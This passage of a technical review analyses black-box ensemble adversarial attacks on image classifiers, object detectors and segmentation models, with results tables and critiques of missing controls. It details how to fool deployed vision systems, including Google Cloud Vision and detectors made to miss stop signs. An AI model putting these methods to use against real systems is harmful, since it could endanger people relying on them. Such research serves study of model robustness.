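| 2 | raises surrogate 1 | 0.0547 | 0.0498 | 0.0498 | 1.05 |
| 3 | lowers surrogate 1 | 0.0452 | 0.0503 | 0.0503 | 1.25 |
| 4 | keeps the weights of query 2, raises surrogate 2 | 0.0545 | 0.0545 | 0.0495 | 1.10 |
| 5 | keeps the weights of query 2, lowers surrogate 2 | 0.0550 | 0.0450 | 0.0500 | 0.90 |

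The attacker would continue from the weights of query 5 and turn to surrogate 3.

The budget of 50 queries allows 24 complete updates after the equal-weight query. The attacker cycles through the surrogates, adjusting each one's weight once and four of them a second time. Every weight stays between about 0.036 and 0.066, so the attacker never comes close to dropping a surrogate or relying on one alone.

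A single update changes the perturbation only slightly, because PGD uses only the sign of the weighted gradient sum. Raising one surrogate's weight by 10% relative to the rest can reverse a colour value's direction only where the surrogates' gradients almost cancel out. If all 20 gradients were equally long and unrelated to one another, the change would reverse roughly 0.7% of the values in the first PGD step, or about 1,000 of 150,528. Treating the gradients as unrelated is reasonable for ImageNet, where Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured average cosines of about 0.006 between those of different surrogates (*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, 2025). Later PGD steps start from slightly different images, so the difference can grow.

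In practice, the gradients differ in length, and a surrogate with a steeper loss has more influence at the same weight. If one network's gradient were twice as long as another's, 24 updates of this size could not equalize their influence.

### Maps of the victim's loss

To show why the weights matter, Cai and colleagues plotted the victim's loss as a function of the weights for three surrogates (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet). The weights add up to 1, so each combination corresponds to a point in a triangle. One surrogate has all the weight at each corner, two share it equally at the midpoint of each edge, and all three share it equally at the centre. The colour of each point shows the victim's loss for the perturbation built with those weights, from red for high to blue for low.

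One map shows an image attacked on VGG-19, another the same image on ResNet-34, and a third a different image on ResNet-34. Cai and colleagues conclude that arbitrary weights often fail and that an attacker has to adjust the weights for each image and target model.

The maps show a favourable case, because each victim has a close relative among the surrogates (VGG-16 for VGG-19 and ResNet-18 for ResNet-34). Shifting weight toward that relative is more likely to matter than it would be for an unrelated victim. The maps also cover the whole triangle, while the actual search stays near the centre. With three equally weighted surrogates, raising one weight by 10% moves the search about 3% of the way from the centre to that surrogate's corner. With 20 surrogates, it moves the search 0.5% of the way.

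An overview diagram in the paper shows a search with three surrogates that goes from equal weights to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 within six queries, after which a butterfly image is classified as a primate. With steps of a tenth of the starting weight, that change in weights would take more than 20 updates, or over 40 queries. The diagram explains the idea well, but it makes the search look much wider than the one with 20 surrogates.

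### Does each query continue from the last perturbation?

If the attack succeeds after such small weight changes on images where the equal-weight query failed, something besides the weights may be helping, most obviously a warm start. With a warm start, PGD continues from the last perturbation instead of restarting from the clean image.

Cai and colleagues' pseudocode suggests a warm start but doesn't confirm it. The inner procedure takes an initial perturbation as an input, which would be unnecessary if PGD always started from zero. The attacker also stores the better perturbation after every update, but has to do so anyway to return it at the end. The line that builds the raised and lowered versions gives no starting point, and the label "Re-initialize" in the overview diagram could mean either a warm start or a start from zero.

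With a warm start, the image in the first query has had ten PGD steps, and the images in the second and third have had 20. After 24 updates, the surviving perturbation has had 250. Extra steps probably help targeted attacks even when the weights stay the same. Yang, Zhang and colleagues use 100 steps, which they describe as common practice, in their own targeted attacks and ten in their untargeted ones. An image that fails at the first query might therefore succeed at a later one simply because PGD has run for longer.

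Starting from the clean image each time would remove this advantage, but the attacker would still get up to 50 attempts with slightly different perturbations and need only one to work. When the first image narrowly fails, a later one may succeed even if the attacker picks the weights blindly.

A simple control for the warm start would keep all the weights at 0.05, continue PGD and query the victim after every ten steps. Any advantage of BASES over this run would come from changing the weights. Cai and colleagues report no such control. They compare BASES with a search that follows the exact gradient of the victim's loss, but both searches change the weights. In another comparison, they start Square Attack from the equal-weight perturbation, but it then alters the image without further PGD steps on the surrogates.

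Cai and colleagues tried five values of the step size $\eta$, from 0.001 to 0.02, on 100 images with VGG-19 as the victim, and the results hardly changed. Shuffling the order of the surrogates in five ways made no difference either. Cai and colleagues take the first result as a sign of robustness, but it may mean that most of the gain came from extra PGD steps or repeated attempts rather than from changing the weights. At 0.001, the raised weight is only about 2% higher than the others, so if changing the weights produced most of the gain, steps 20 times as large should have worked better. This isn't proof, since the equal-weight query already succeeds on many images and leaves few on which the step size could matter.

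Three years later, *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) came closest to providing the missing control. It tested whether ensemble attackers need the victim's feedback at all, comparing eight attacks, including BASES and GFCS, using a plain average of the surrogates as a baseline. Across 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it found that refining an attack with queries brought little or no benefit. An attacker who queried the victim only to check for success, without updating any weights, did better than one who used the refinement strategies.

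That finding is strong evidence against crediting the weight search with every success after the first query. It doesn't fully settle the question for Cai and colleagues' own experiments, because in many of the benchmark's settings the victim is adversarially trained or comes from a different family than the surrogates. If no surrogate resembles the victim, the attacker has little to gain from shifting weight among the surrogates.

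### What a query costs to compute

BASES saves queries by doing far more computation. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through every surrogate, so ten steps with 20 surrogates take 200 backward passes for a single query. In GFCS, one backward pass gives a direction that the attacker can test with both signs, so each query takes between half a backward pass and one. One BASES query therefore takes as many backward passes as 200 to 400 GFCS queries.

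Cai and colleagues measured how long it takes to prepare one query on an Nvidia GeForce RTX 2080 Ti. The last column is for an attacker who uses all 50 queries.

| Surrogates | Backward passes per query | Time per query | Time for 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 2.4 s | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 100 | 9.6 s | 8 minutes |
| 20 | 200 | 18 s | 15 minutes |

Cai and colleagues list this computing time among the method's limitations but consider the total small, because most of their attacks need only a few queries. The difficult images, however, take a quarter of an hour each. A faster card shortens these times without changing the ratio to GFCS. The attacker can also spread the work over several cards, since within a step the surrogates' gradients can be computed independently, as can the raised and lowered versions. The ten PGD steps still have to run in sequence.

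GFCS is the better choice when a service charges little and allows thousands of submissions, because it needs much less computing. The other attack is worth its 18 seconds of preparation if the service blocks a customer after a few suspicious images.

### Using only some surrogates at each step

The inner level can use just some of the surrogates in each PGD step. Yang, Zhang and colleagues propose the Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA), which draws a new random subset of surrogates before each step and averages their logits with equal weights. If SEA draws four of 20 surrogates at each of ten steps, each surrogate has an 11% chance of never being drawn, so a typical attack uses about 18 of them. The attack takes 40 backward passes, compared with 200 if every step used all 20 surrogates.

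SEA is a pure transfer attack. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images with an l-infinity bound of 16, against two convolutional networks, two transformers and four defended models. With momentum, which carries part of each step's gradient over to the next, the average untargeted success rates were:

| Surrogates in each step | Backward passes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same 4 of 20 | 40 | 72.6% |
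| A new random 4 of 20 | 40 | 88.4% |
| All 20 | 200 | 93.2% |

Random subsets thus recovered about three quarters of the gain from using the full pool, with a fifth of the computation. The advantage was smaller when Yang, Zhang and colleagues combined SEA with stronger transfer techniques. With a technique that steers the attack toward flat regions of the loss, the three rates were 92.9%, 95.9% and 97.6%. Random subsets beat a fixed set of the same size by an average of 8.5 percentage points across eight techniques.

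They attribute this to diversity across the steps. In a smaller test on the four defended models, using the same three surrogates throughout succeeded on 30.8% of images. Drawing three out of four at each step raised this to 35.1%. Using all four at every step added only another 0.1 points, so the fourth surrogate helped almost as much when it was used in only some steps.

More elaborate ways of combining the surrogates did worse. AdaEA, which reweights them according to their contributions but without querying the victim, reached 73.8% with four surrogates, barely more than equal weights. It took 88.7 minutes for the 1,000 images, while SEA took 5.9. With two surrogates per step, choosing the subsets by optimisation gave 83.0%, compared with 85.5% for random draws that used every surrogate exactly once. This suggests that, for pure transfer attacks, using many surrogates matters more than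 finding the right weight for each.

SEA's 5.9 minutes is about 0.35 seconds per image for 40 backward passes, compared with 2.4 seconds for Cai and colleagues. The surrogates differ, but newer hardware and processing many images at once probably explain most of the difference in time, so the 18 seconds per query could fall considerably even with all 20 surrogates.

The evidence for targeted attacks is more limited. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested them with only four surrogates. Against four adversarially trained models, drawing three surrogates at each step succeeded on 33.1% of images, compared with 22.1% when the three were fixed. Drawing two succeeded on 30.4% and took a third less time.

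Using random subsets of surrogates in BASES would reduce the computation per query to roughly that of a four-surrogate ensemble, but it would add noise to the outer level's comparison of raised and lowered weights if the attacker drew subsets independently for each. Under the rough assumptions used above, the raised and lowered weights move about 1.4% of the colour values in different directions in a PGD step, while two independently drawn subsets of four differ on more than 40%. The victim's loss would therefore depend mostly on which subsets were drawn and hardly at all on which weights were better. Using the same sequence of subsets for both sets of weights would remove that noise without extra computation.

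## What the BASES experiments found

Cai and colleagues concentrated on targeted attacks because nearly every method succeeded when any wrong class would do. They used 1,000 ImageNet-like images from a 2017 competition, each with a target class assigned by the organisers. The victim models were VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, all convolutional networks. Attacks could change each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. BASES used 20 surrogates and was limited to 50 queries per image, while rival attacks were allowed 500.

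The table gives the success rates of the targeted attacks, with the average number of queries in brackets. ODS here means a search that uses only ODS directions, and TREMBA is an attack built around a trained generator.

| Attack | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | 95.9% (3.0) | 99.4% (1.8) | 99.7% (1.8) |
| GFCS | 89.1% (101) | 95.2% (76) | 92.9% (86) |
| TREMBA | 89.2% (92) | 90.5% (70) | 85.1% (100) |
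| ODS | 49.0% (261) | 49.7% (266) | 42.7% (270) |

BASES has a success rate four to seven percentage points higher than the next best attack and needs at least 30 times fewer queries than any of the other attacks.

P-RGF almost never succeeded in this test, but the code may explain why. Cai and colleagues ran the version that came with GFCS, and Lord and colleagues describe that version as supporting only untargeted attacks. Unless Cai and colleagues extended it, the result is not evidence of how well P-RGF works.

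In untargeted attacks, BASES, GFCS, TREMBA and ODS all succeeded on at least 98% of images. On average, BASES needed between one and two queries, TREMBA 2.4 to 7.5, GFCS 14 to 16 and ODS 38 to 54. The equal-weight query alone succeeded on more than 94% of images, leaving fewer than 6% for the weight search.

### TREMBA: searching with a trained generator

Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, trained a network to produce perturbations. Its encoder compresses the image into a list of numbers $z$, and its decoder $D$ turns $z$ into a perturbation:

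$$\delta = \varepsilon \tanh(D(z))$$

The tanh function returns values between −1 and 1, so the perturbation always stays within the l-infinity bound $\varepsilon$. Huang and Zhang train the encoder and decoder until the perturbations push four surrogates toward one chosen class. They then keep the network fixed and search over $z$, which has 1,568 entries for an ImageNet image. In each step, they draw 20 random variations $\nu_i$ around the current $z$, query the victim with the perturbation from each, and update

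$$z \leftarrow z - \frac{\eta}{20\,\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{20} L_i\,(\nu_i - z)$$

where $L_i$ is the victim's loss for variation $i$, which the attacker wants to lower, and $\sigma$ sets the spread of the variations. This is a numerical gradient estimate, as in RGF, but over 1,568 numbers instead of 150,528. The perturbations contain recognisable patterns of the target class, such as fish scales for the tench. Huang and Zhang expect these patterns to transfer better than the noise-like perturbations that PGD produces.

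In the TREMBA paper's own targeted test on VGG-19, with a perturbation bound of 0.05 (about 13 steps out of 255) and up to 50,000 queries per image, TREMBA succeeded on 99.72% of images with an average of 285 queries. P-RGF succeeded on 99.17% with an average of 3,704 queries. TREMBA's main drawback is that it needs a separate generator for each target class, so an attacker who wants to reach any ImageNet class would have to train 1,000 generators.

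Lord and colleagues left TREMBA out of their experiments because it works only under the l-infinity norm and needs this extra training. Cai and colleagues compared it with GFCS and found that TREMBA was ahead at small query counts, but GFCS caught up after nearly 100 queries. By the end of the query budget, the two were level on VGG-19 and GFCS led on the other two victim models.

Huang and Zhang also correct for a problem with average query counts. The averages in the table above evidently cover only successful attacks. If ODS's failures on VGG-19 had counted as 500 queries each, they alone would have contributed 255 to its average of 261. Huang and Zhang charge an attack the full limit $Q$ for the additional share of images on which the best attack succeeded:

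$$q_i^* = \frac{(s_{\max} - s_i)\,Q + s_i\,q_i}{s_{\max}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the success rate of attack $i$, $q_i$ is its average query count over successes, and $s_{\max}$ is the highest success rate. With $Q$ = 500, the VGG-19 averages rise to about 120 for TREMBA, 129 for GFCS and 378 for ODS, while BASES stays at 3.0. Leaving out failures therefore does not explain the low query count for BASES.

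### What the first query achieves

Most of the targeted attacks succeeded before the weight search began. On DenseNet-121, the equal-weight query succeeded on 75.5% of images. On VGG-19, in a smaller run of 100 images, it succeeded on 54%, and the search raised this to 96% within 50 queries.

These rates are high for a targeted attack that relies only on transfer, since the earlier transfer attack MIM reached about 20% at best. On DenseNet-121, BASES had a higher success rate with this one query than ODS had with 500.

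The published averages also give a rough estimate of how many queries the search needed on the remaining images. On DenseNet-121, the successful attacks used 0.994 × 1.8 = 1.79 queries per image in the test set. The first query succeeded on 75.5% of images, which accounts for 0.755 of this. The other 1.03 come from the 23.9% of images on which the search succeeded, so those images took about 4.3 queries each on average, including the first. The same calculation gives about 5.6 for VGG-19, if the equal-weight query also succeeded on 54% of the full set.

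A typical successful search thus ended during the second or third weight update. By then the attacker had changed only two or three of the 20 weights, each by about a tenth. Such small changes probably don't explain the whole gain.

Cai and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the target class, using 100 images and DenseNet-121 as the victim:

| Target class | Average probability before the attack | Success rate | Average queries | Most queries |
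|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's second choice | 0.08 | 100% | 1.02 | 2 |
| Assigned by the competition | 0.000009 | 100% | 1.64 | 13 |
| Victim's last choice | 0.00000002 | 97% | 2.20 | 15 |

The first query usually succeeded even when the target was the class that the victim model rated least likely. In the last row, every success came within 15 queries, and the remaining 35 queries did not help on the other three images. This suggests that the search succeeds early or not at all, although three images are very few. The pattern gives no reason to expect much from a larger query budget with the same surrogates.

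### Replacing the weight search with Square Attack

Cai and colleagues tested whether the first query is strong enough that any score-based attack could succeed from there. Their hybrid attack starts from the equal-weight perturbation and, if that fails, switches to Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image without using the surrogates again.

Out of every 1,000 images on DenseNet-121, the first query succeeds on 755. Square Attack, with up to 500 queries, succeeds on 83 (33.9%) of the remaining 245, after an average of 238 queries. This brings the total to 838 successes. BASES reaches 994, so its weight search must have succeeded on 239 of the 245, with a limit of 50 queries.

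| Victim | Equal-weight start, then Square Attack | BASES |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 64.7% (34.1 queries) | 95.9% (3.0) |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.8% (24.5 queries) | 99.4% (1.8) |
| ResNeXt-50 | 84.3% (24.7 queries) | 99.7% (1.8) |

Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of dimensions, since Square Attack searches over the whole image and BASES over 20 weights. Zheng and colleagues also credit the low-dimensional search with reducing queries.

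The control shows that a good starting image is not enough. But Square Attack is a weak comparison, because it usually needs far more than 500 queries for a targeted attack, as it did in Ma and colleagues' tests. Each square also overwrites part of a perturbation that PGD has fitted closely to 20 networks. Starting GFCS from the same image would have been a harder test, because both attacks would then have kept using the surrogates after the first query. Cai and colleagues don't report that test, so we can't tell from the control how much of the benefit comes from searching over weights and how much comes from continuing to use surrogates at all.

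### How much the victim's feedback matters

BASES adjusts one ensemble weight at a time. To test whether this makes the attack less successful, Cai and colleagues compared it with an attacker who has full access to the victim and can therefore use the gradient of the victim's loss to update all the weights together. Both had similar success rates with 4, 10 and 20 surrogates, so Cai and colleagues conclude that adjusting one weight at a time works as well as following the full gradient.

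Another possible explanation is that many small weight changes work about equally well, so an attacker gains nothing from knowing the best one. The exact gradient would then offer no advantage, regardless of how well the simpler search performed.

An experiment on victims that return only labels gives some support to this second explanation. Labels alone can't guide the weight search, so Cai and colleagues ran the search against VGG-19 instead, continued it even after a success, and saved the perturbation from every round. They then submitted the saved perturbations to the actual victim one at a time until one worked.

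The BASES experiments tested the attack on six victim models, using 100 images. Targeted attacks succeeded on almost all images against five of them: a MobileNet-v2, a ResNet-34, an EfficientNet-B2, a RegNet and a ConvNeXt-Base. Against the sixth, a large vision transformer called ViT-L-16, the first perturbation in the sequence succeeded on 18% of images, and the whole sequence succeeded on 63%.

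That is a gain of 45 percentage points on a victim that had no influence on the weights. The gain was 42 points on VGG-19, whose scores the attacker used to adjust the weights. VGG-19 and a vision transformer are very different networks, so weights are unlikely to suit the transformer just because they suit VGG-19. It seems more likely that the attacker benefited from having many attempts, or that the later perturbations were stronger on most networks. VGG-19's scores may have helped to select such perturbations, so the victim's feedback could still matter in the ordinary attack. But the result agrees with Brau and colleagues' finding that refining the weights with queries adds little.

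### A large pool, and a similar one

Success rates rose with the size of the surrogate pool. In the runs with 100 images, 20 surrogates gave a 100% success rate on DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, and 10 gave 98% on DenseNet-121. With four surrogates, success rates were much lower on all three victim models, although they still rose quickly over the first queries.

However, Cai and colleagues did not change only the number of surrogates. As they enlarged the pool, they also added closer relatives of the victims:

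| Surrogates | Relatives of VGG-19 | Relatives of DenseNet-121 | Relatives of ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | VGG-16 | none | ResNet-18 |
| 10 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 | ResNet-18, ResNeXt-101 |
| 20 | VGG-16, VGG-13 | DenseNet-161, DenseNet-201 | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, Wide-ResNet-50, ResNeXt-101 |

The high success rate on DenseNet-121 with ten surrogates may be due to the number of surrogates or to the addition of DenseNet-161, which is from the same family as the victim. Replacing every surrogate from that family with an unrelated network would separate the two explanations. Without this test, the results don't show how BASES would perform against a design the attacker has never seen.

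Including close relatives of the victim model in the surrogate pool does not guarantee success. VGG-19 had two in the pool of 20 and was still the hardest of the three main victims to attack. ViT-L-16 had a smaller version of itself, ViT-B-16, in the pool, but the other 19 surrogates were convolutional networks, and ViT-B-16 had only about a twentieth of the total weight throughout the search. The make-up of the whole pool therefore probably matters more than its closest member. The low starting success rate of 18% on ViT-L-16 also fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that the difference between convolutional networks and transformers affects transfer more than other design choices do.

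Cai and colleagues' most lopsided comparison used an even more uniform pool of surrogates. On TinyImageNet, they used 16 surrogates (eight VGGs, five ResNets and three DenseNets) to attack a DenseNet-121 and two versions of ResNeXt-101. They mainly compared BASES with Simulator Attack, which relies on a network trained in advance to imitate unknown victim models.

| Attack on TinyImageNet | Targeted: success | Targeted: average queries | Untargeted: success | Untargeted: average queries |
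|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | 100% | 1.5 to 2.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Simulator Attack | 84% to 90% | 1,959 to 2,558 | 97% to 99% | 811 to 1,445 |

Cai and colleagues calculate that Simulator Attack needs 1,279 times as many queries as BASES for one of the targeted victims. In the untargeted attacks, the average of 1.0 queries means that the equal-weight perturbation worked on almost every image. The very large ratio in the untargeted column is therefore due to transfer from similar networks, not to the weight search.

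### Google's labelling service

Cai and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose architecture and training data they did not know. The service has a much broader set of labels than ImageNet. They chose 100 images that it labelled correctly, lowered the perturbation bound to 12/255 and used all 20 surrogates. The attack succeeded on 91% of the images with an average of 2.9 queries.

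Any change in the top label counted as success, which is a loose criterion. If a service lists "dog", "mammal" and "pet" for a photograph of a dog, an attack succeeds by moving "mammal" into first place, even though every label is still correct. Huang and Zhang, who had used the same criterion, acknowledge this problem with one of the attacks they compared with their own, TREMBA. In their example, the other attack's new labels were hard to call wrong, whereas TREMBA had changed the label for a shark to "green". Guo and colleagues had set a harder task on the same service by requiring SimBA to remove all of the top three labels.

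Cai and colleagues point out that TREMBA had needed eight queries on average in a similar test. But in that test Huang and Zhang attacked only ten images and succeeded on nine, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, so we can't rank the attacks from these two tests. The BASES result shows that attacks using ImageNet surrogates can disturb a service with different labels. Others could check how often these attacks cause serious errors, because Cai and colleagues published the images and the service's responses with their code.

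### Does the simple method beat the elaborate ones?

GFCS is about as simple as BASES, so simplicity doesn't explain the gap between them. Both attackers had the same 20 surrogates. Cai and colleagues attribute BASES's lead to its use of all 20 for every query, while GFCS uses one. They carefully adapted GFCS to the l-infinity bound and found that it did as well there as under its original l2 bound, so the change of norm was not a serious handicap. BASES also did better than GFCS under the l2 bound.

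GFCS's step length made very low query counts impossible on hard images. GFCS needs at least 13 accepted steps of 1.3 levels before any colour value reaches the bound of 16, whereas BASES can reach it before the first query. The large pool may also have hurt GFCS, because targeted attacks often need the fallback, which begins only after 40 failed queries with 20 surrogates. A run with fewer surrogates, or one where GFCS followed the summed gradient of all 20, would have shown how much of the gap these choices explain.

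The comparison with TREMBA is the best test of a simple method against an elaborate one, but the two attacks used different numbers of surrogates. Cai and colleagues used Huang and Zhang's published generators, which were trained on four surrogates, because training new ones on 20 would have taken a lot of computation. Generators were available for only six target classes, all animals, so TREMBA also had different targets from the other attacks. Huang and Zhang had trained the generators for perturbations of up to 8/255, half the bound in this experiment.

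Cai and colleagues also report results that allow a fairer comparison, because the smallest BASES pool follows the four surrogate architectures behind TREMBA. With these four, BASES has the higher success rate at low query counts, but TREMBA overtakes it if the attacker can make more queries. The higher final success rate of BASES in the main table therefore depends on its 16 additional surrogates. The ability to add surrogates is still a practical advantage, since an attacker can add a pretrained network to BASES without training anything, while TREMBA would need a new generator for every target class.

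Although BASES is simple, it takes a lot of computation. On VGG-19, a successful attack takes 600 backward passes on average, compared with 50 to 100 for GFCS. TREMBA needs none during the attack, but Huang and Zhang's training settings, 500 rounds over 49,000 images and four surrogates, imply about 98 million for each generator. Counting only these passes, an attacker would have to attack roughly 160,000 images with the same target class before TREMBA took less computation than BASES.

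## 2023 to 2026: weight search beyond image classification

In the supplement to their 2022 paper, Cai and colleagues ran the BASES weight search on object detectors. A detector returns a list of objects, each with a class, a box and a confidence score. Two detectors may list different numbers of objects, so an attacker can't simply average their outputs. BASES can still be applied because it only adds up the surrogates' losses, and every detector has a training loss.

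### Making stop signs disappear

They attacked 100 photographs of stop signs and counted a success whenever the victim no longer detected the sign. The attacker used the victim's confidence in the sign as feedback, had 50 queries, and could change each colour value by up to 16 steps out of 255. They started with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates, then added FreeAnchor, DETR and CenterNet, in that order. The table gives success rates, with average query counts in brackets.

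| Surrogates | RetinaNet | RepPoints | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% (8.5) | 86% (8.0) | 74% (8.5) |
| 3 | 100% (3.9) | 99% (2.8) | 95% (5.4) |
| 4 | 100% (2.2) | 98% (2.2) | 97% (2.1) |
| 5 | 100% (2.0) | 99% (2.1) | 99% (2.1) |

With two surrogates, the first query succeeded on 27% of the RetinaNet images, and later queries tripled that rate. Because the two weights add up to 1, there is only one number to search over. As in the classifier tests, extra PGD steps or repeated attempts may explain part of the gain.

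The larger pools also included models related to the victims. The success rate against RetinaNet reached 100% when FreeAnchor was added, which uses the same architecture but a different training procedure. The average number of queries against Deformable DETR fell from 5.4 to 2.1 when DETR was added. Hiding an object is also a fairly easy goal, since the attacker doesn't care what the detector reports in its place.

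### Losses on different scales

*Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) pursues the harder goal of making a detector report a chosen wrong class for an object. It also attacks segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel.

Most classifiers are trained with the same loss, cross-entropy, so their losses are similar in size. A detector's loss is a sum of several terms that vary with its design. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies them, so its loss includes terms for the proposals. YOLOv3 has no such terms because it works in a single stage. On 500 images, YOLOv3's loss in targeted attacks was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's.

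With equal weights, some surrogates then have far more influence than others. Suppose surrogate A has a loss of 50 and surrogate B a loss of 1, and A's gradient is also about 50 times as long. At one colour value, A's slope is +5 and B's is −1. Relative to its loss, B is ten times as sensitive to this value as A. But with equal weights the slopes add to +4, so the attacker lowers the value, which proportionally reduces A's loss a little and increases B's a lot.

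PGD under an l-infinity bound uses only the sign of this sum. If the entries of the two gradients are unrelated and normally distributed, a step moves 99.4% of the colour values in the right direction for A but only 50.6% for B, which is close to chance. B therefore has almost no effect on the attack, although the attacker nominally uses two surrogates.

Cai, Tan and Asif correct this by giving surrogate $i$ the weight

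$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j(x)}{N\, L_i(x)}$$

where $L_i(x)$ is its loss on the original image for the attacker's goal. A gets 51/100 = 0.51 and B gets 51/2 = 25.5, so each contributes 25.5 to the total. At the colour value above, the weighted slopes are now +2.55 and −25.5, and the attacker raises the value instead. Under the same assumptions as before, each step is right for either surrogate at 75% of the values.

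With these weights, the attacker minimises a multiple of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{L_i(x')}{L_i(x)}$$

so each loss counts as a fraction of its starting value. Reducing A's loss from 50 to 25 is worth as much as reducing B's from 1 to 0.5. This takes no queries, because the attacker holds all the surrogates. It balances losses and not gradients, however. If a large part of a surrogate's loss hardly changes with the image, the formula lowers the weight of a model that had little influence to begin with.

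A weight search could correct the imbalance by itself, but slowly. If each update changed a weight by a tenth of its starting value, as in BASES, an attacker with two surrogates would need about 19 updates, or 38 queries, to correct a ratio of 50 to 1, even if every update went in the right direction.

### What balancing and feedback each add

After balancing, the attacker uses the victim's feedback to adjust the weights one at a time, as in BASES. Cai, Tan and Asif tested balancing and weight adjustment separately, with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates and at most five queries, which is enough to adjust each weight once. They used 500 images each from the VOC and COCO datasets. In each image, they picked one object at random and a target class that the victim had not detected anywhere in the image. An attack succeeded if the victim then reported that class in a box whose intersection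 with the object's region was more than 0.3 of their combined area.

The table shows success rates for a bound of 10/255. The victim columns are averages over RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN, FoveaBox, FreeAnchor and DETR.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN (surrogate, VOC) | YOLOv3 (surrogate, VOC) | Five victims, VOC | Five victims, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no search | 27.9% | 91.5% | 9.8% | 4.6% |
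| Search only | 61.4% | 99.4% | 24.2% | 15.0% |
| Balancing only | 71.1% | 85.7% | 27.9% | 16.0% |
| Balancing and search | 86.0% | 96.9% | 48.7% | 30.6% |
| Context-aware attack | 55.8% | 75.6% | 27.2% | 15.5% |

In the first row, the attack fails on most images even against Faster R-CNN, which the attacker has full access to. Balancing prevents many of these failures and nearly triples the success rate on the VOC victims, without any feedback. It does slightly better than the search alone, which amounts to BASES, and matches the context-aware attack. That earlier method tries up to five prepared plans based on the other objects in the scene and fixes Faster R-CNN's weight at four times YOLOv3's.

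At a bound of 30, either step alone reaches an average of 48% on the VOC victims, and the two together reach 76%. The combination also did better than either step alone when Cai, Tan and Asif replaced YOLOv3 with Deformable DETR.

The effect of the search is harder to interpret than that of the balancing. The search raised the success rate on both surrogates, although moving weight from one to the other should normally help one and hurt the other. The best weights differ between images, which could explain why both rates rose. A simpler possible explanation is that the attacker benefited from longer optimisation or from having five attempts.

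In a test of pool size, Faster R-CNN alone averaged 28.7% across the five victims. Adding YOLOv3 at equal weight cut the average to 9.8%, and balancing raised it only to 27.9%. The pair beat Faster R-CNN alone only when the attacker also used feedback. Larger pools did better. With five surrogates, balancing and search together averaged 67.7%, though the attack failed on nearly half of the images against DETR, the only transformer among the victims.

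Most of the gain from feedback came in the first two steps, and improvement levelled off towards ten queries, much as it had on classifiers. In attacks that only hide objects, ten queries with five surrogates reduced another detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 0.54 to zero. Two conventional query attacks used 1,837 and 3,500 queries and reduced it to 0.04 and 0.20, respectively.

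Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection*, later tested the method and found no benefit from more queries. With Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates, one query lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision by 23.6% and ten queries lowered it by 22.6%. YOLOv3's average precision fell by 19.7% with either one or ten queries. This is limited evidence against the search, because each victim was also a surrogate and lowering overall precision is a different goal from planting a chosen label.

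Perturbations tuned on RetinaNet were also tested on other detectors. Going from two surrogates to four increased the loss of precision on DETR from 16.6% to 25.5%. On the larger version of Grounding DINO, a newer detector pretrained on images and text, the loss rose only from 4.1% to 6.1%, while random noise alone caused a 2.5% loss.

Attacks without victim feedback still use loss balancing. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an attack that repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of each surrogate's loss from its weight and then normalises the weights, which stops large losses from dominating. Unlike the 2023 formula, which sets equal contributions once, this rule keeps moving weight toward the surrogate with the smallest loss, so it may give too little weight to a surrogate that is simply hard to fool.

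### Segmentation models

The segmentation surrogates all used cross-entropy and had losses of similar size, so balancing mattered less and the results mainly show the effect of the queries. Cai, Tan and Asif attacked street scenes with a perturbation bound of 8/255. They picked the class that covered the largest area, often the road, and tried to get that whole region labeled as a class to which the model gave a very low probability there. The table gives the share of the region's pixels that took the target label.

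| Victim | 2 surrogates, no feedback | 2 surrogates, 20 queries | 5 surrogates, no feedback | 5 surrogates, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 52% | 84% | 52% | 93% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 48% | 83% | 52% | 89% |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 12% | 52% | 24% | 69% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 11% | 47% | 16% | 70% |

The second half of each victim's name is its backbone, the network that extracts features from the image. All the surrogates had a ResNet-50 backbone, so the attack started much better on the first two victims, which share that backbone. With two surrogates and only one free weight, 20 queries improved the attack on the ResNet-101 victims to about where it had started on the ResNet-50 victims. But the attack improved nearly as much on the ResNet-50 victims, so the gap barely narrowed.

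Choosing surrogates similar to the victim can still help an attack more than feedback from queries. Cai, Tan and Asif ran untargeted attacks on VOC images against a PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone. They measured the average overlap between predicted and correct regions, which was 78.5% without an attack. Attacks using six ResNet-50 surrogates and 20 queries lowered it to 18.1%. Attacks using six ResNet-101 surrogates lowered it to 12.5% without feedback and to 4.0% with 20 queries.

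Because the method only needs losses, an attacker can also combine detectors and segmentation models in one ensemble. Perturbations made on detectors alone had little effect on a segmentation model, and vice versa. With two surrogates of each kind, a single perturbation could make both RetinaNet and PSPNet label a car as a traffic light. Success rates for both tasks were 60% to 70% at a perturbation bound of 10, and above 80% at a bound of 20.

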